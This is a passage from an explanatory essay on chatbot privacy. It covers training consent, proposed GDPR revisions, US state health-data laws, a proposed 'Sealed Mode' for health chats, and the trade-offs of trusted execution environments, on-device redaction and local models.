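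The concern that volunteers may not be typical users is stronger. Companies could reduce the problem by inviting a random sample of users, explaining who might read their chats, and perhaps paying them. They could also require every user to choose whether to take part, on a screen where neither answer is preselected. Anthropic's 2025 screen would have come close to this if its switch had not been on by default.

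Opt-in seems the fairer rule, particularly for conversations about health, but it governs only training.

### Rules under revision in Europe and the United States

European privacy law may loosen. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the package as part of the Commission's effort to "radically lighten the regulatory load" while keeping high standards.

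One proposed change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that the GDPR might not cover information held by a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person. This could have benefited a contractor reading chats without names. Another would in effect write the opt-out model into law, by confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI while giving people an unconditional right to object.

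Member states have resisted the first change. In comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France and Poland welcomed its removal from a compromise text in March. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, called the compromise a step back from the brink, but said the provisions on AI development remained unresolved and lawmakers should reject the whole package.

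Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) disagrees, calling those provisions a necessary answer to questions that privacy regulators had left open. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on a separate AI part of the package on 7 May. The GDPR part has moved more slowly. An undated law firm note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, says the Parliament had yet to take a position and that the current rules apply in the meantime.

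In the United States, legal protection depends on the state and sometimes on how a company presents its product. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, requires consent to collect health data beyond what a company needs to provide the service someone asked for, so a company would probably need consent to train a model on a Seattle resident's description of their headaches. The act also lets residents sue over violations.

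Utah's HB 452, a 2025 law, restricts companies from selling what people tell mental health chatbots or using it to target ads. But it covers only chatbots that the company presents as able to provide therapy, or that a reasonable person would think can provide it. ChatGPT may well fall outside that definition, even though many people use it for mental health support.

### What Sealed Mode would change

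Christakis proposes design changes that companies could make without waiting for lawmakers, including two simple ones. Providers should let users keep their chat history without allowing training, as OpenAI already does and Google does not, and should stop a click on a feedback icon from overriding an opt-out. Both changes would give users a more genuine choice about training, but neither would limit what a company stores or what its safety staff can read.

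Sealed Mode is more ambitious. It would give health and similar subjects a separate, clearly labelled space with six default protections:

- no training on these chats, apart from narrow safety exceptions defined in advance
- a separate memory, which the user can view and delete and which never affects other chats
- no ads, and no use of the chats to choose ads elsewhere
- short retention with rapid deletion
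- human reading only in exceptional cases, under set criteria that auditors can check
- tight controls on staff access, with logs that nobody can alter and regular independent reviews

The woman in Lyon could return to the same conversation for three weeks to record how her headaches changed, which a temporary chat doesn't allow. If she later asked about mattresses in an ordinary chat, her notes about the headaches could not influence the reply or the ad. Contractors like those in Project Lily wouldn't see the notes either.

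Many people want something like this. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information. Sealed Mode wouldn't fully satisfy them, since it has to store some information to remember a patient's history.

Users also largely have to trust the company to honor the six protections. Christakis recommends adding cryptography, but if nobody at the company can read a sealed chat, staff can't review it in exceptional cases, as the full proposal would allow. Any chat that staff can review, a court can probably obtain too. A provider would have to choose between full sealing and staff review, or build a narrow way for certain chats to leave the sealed system.

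Christakis acknowledges that the recommendations "need to be tested". A trial should find out whether people use the mode without being asked to, which seems doubtful because few people open their privacy settings. The chatbot could offer to switch when it detects a health question, but the ordinary system would already have received the first message. A trial should also check whether the label makes people confide more than the protections justify.

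Somebody would have to verify that the mode works as described. Christakis suggests options ranging from a company's own declaration to official certification under the GDPR, but doesn't choose one. A declaration alone seems too weak, because OpenAI quickly narrowed its promise about medical records.

### How sealed hardware keeps the operator out

An ordinary server has to decrypt a message before the model can process it, and the people who run the server can then read it. Some newer processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. Engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment. A chatbot could use it like this:

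1. The user's phone asks the server to prove which software it is running.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the message so that only the program in the isolated area can open it.
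5. The model writes its reply there. The processor encrypts the memory it uses, so an administrator who copies that memory gets gibberish.
6. The server encrypts the reply, sends it to the phone and discards the conversation.

Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for its phones. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses the same principle on chips from AMD and Nvidia, as Christakis describes.

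The third step protects users only if outsiders can inspect the approved software. Apple therefore publishes the software its servers run, gives researchers tools to test it on their own computers, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. This protects users much better than a privacy policy, because phones would refuse to connect to a server whose software had been secretly changed. But inviting researchers to look for flaws doesn't guarantee that a competent person has checked all of the software. Users also have to trust the app that performs the check, which usually comes from the company that runs the servers.

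The chips also have weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack can't be done remotely, but a data centre employee might be able to carry it out. Apple and Meta try to make such attacks harder by preventing anyone from directing a chosen user's messages to a particular machine.

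A system that discards conversations also leaves a court very little to demand. The company would have no conversations to preserve under an order like the one in the New York Times case, unless the court could make it redesign the service. Police could still obtain account records or a copy saved on the phone.

Features are affected most. The server can't use information from a user's earlier chats unless the phone stores it or holds the only key to it. Web searches still send a query to another company. Engineers can't examine a bad answer unless the user chooses to send it to them, so they will probably fix mistakes more slowly.

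### Removing details before sending

Users can also hide some information from the provider. A redaction tool on the user's computer finds names, addresses and account numbers in a message and replaces each with a label such as "Person 1". It keeps a list of the replacements, sends the altered text, and puts the original details back when the reply arrives.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter could do the first part of this job, because anyone can download it. Running it on their own computers protects users much better than OpenAI's use of it, which begins after the company has received the message.

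Redaction works best for documents. A chatbot can explain a clause in a rental contract without the tenant's name or bank details. Redaction is also considerate when the question involves someone else, such as a mother-in-law who never agreed to share her diagnosis. Convenience matters a great deal. In the American privacy-panel experiment, most students hid details once a panel offered to do it for them.

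Redaction protects a personal story much less. The woman in Lyon can remove her name, but she has to mention the three weeks of headaches to get useful advice about them. If she has signed in, OpenAI still knows whose account the message came from. Redaction would mainly protect her from reviewers and from strangers who later obtain the text without the account details.

### Running a model at home

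Users can avoid the provider altogether with a local model, by downloading an open-weight model and a program that runs it entirely on their laptop. Once both are installed, the conversation needs no internet connection. No provider can train on it, show ads beside it or hand it to the police.

A computer's memory limits which models it can run. Engineers often compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, so a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on many ordinary laptops. DeepSeek's full R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need roughly 336 gigabytes. Small models can summarise a letter or improve an email, but they know less and make more mistakes than the best online services. A wrong answer about a frightening symptom could do more harm than a stored chat.

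Running a model locally also makes the user responsible for security. The program may save every conversation on the disk, where a partner, a thief or the police could find it. If the program can search the web, it may send parts of the conversation outside the laptop. Local models suit people with a strong reason for secrecy and some technical confidence, such as a journalist working with a source's documents.

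### When nobody can read a cry for help

A serious drawback of technical limits is that a provider that can't read chats can't warn the police about a planned murder. If OpenAI had used sealed hardware, it might never have known about the Florida man who threatened to kill his former girlfriend.

However, reading chats doesn't guarantee that a company will act, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed. Monitoring also has a drawback that the number of referrals doesn't measure. Christakis argues that people who are unsure about confidentiality censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses. Someone with suicidal thoughts might not mention them to a chatbot for fear of a police visit, and would then miss any advice to seek help.

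A sealed chatbot can still respond to danger by refusing harmful requests and directing people to help, as WhatsApp's head has argued. The provider can also run its abuse classifiers inside the isolated area, where they could show a crisis line or end a conversation without revealing it to anyone. For somebody at risk of suicide, an immediate and well-judged reply may matter more than a review by staff hours later, but it would not have helped the former girlfriend in Florida.

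The classifier could also release a conversation to human reviewers if it found a credible threat to someone else's life. This would preserve some of the most important referrals, but the provider could then read any chat the classifier flagged, including false alarms. The provider couldn't secretly replace the classifier with a more intrusive one, though, because the software's fingerprint would change. Users would need to know about this exception before they started typing, as therapists tell patients when they may break confidentiality.

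Child abuse images need a different solution. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against known images, so a sealed mode that accepts only text, as Meta's did at launch, avoids much of that problem. The provider could accept file uploads only in the ordinary service, where it can check them.

A text-only sealed mode for adults, with a published exception for threats to other people's lives, looks like a reasonable compromise. The exception's value depends on how often reading chats prevents violence, which OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't measure.
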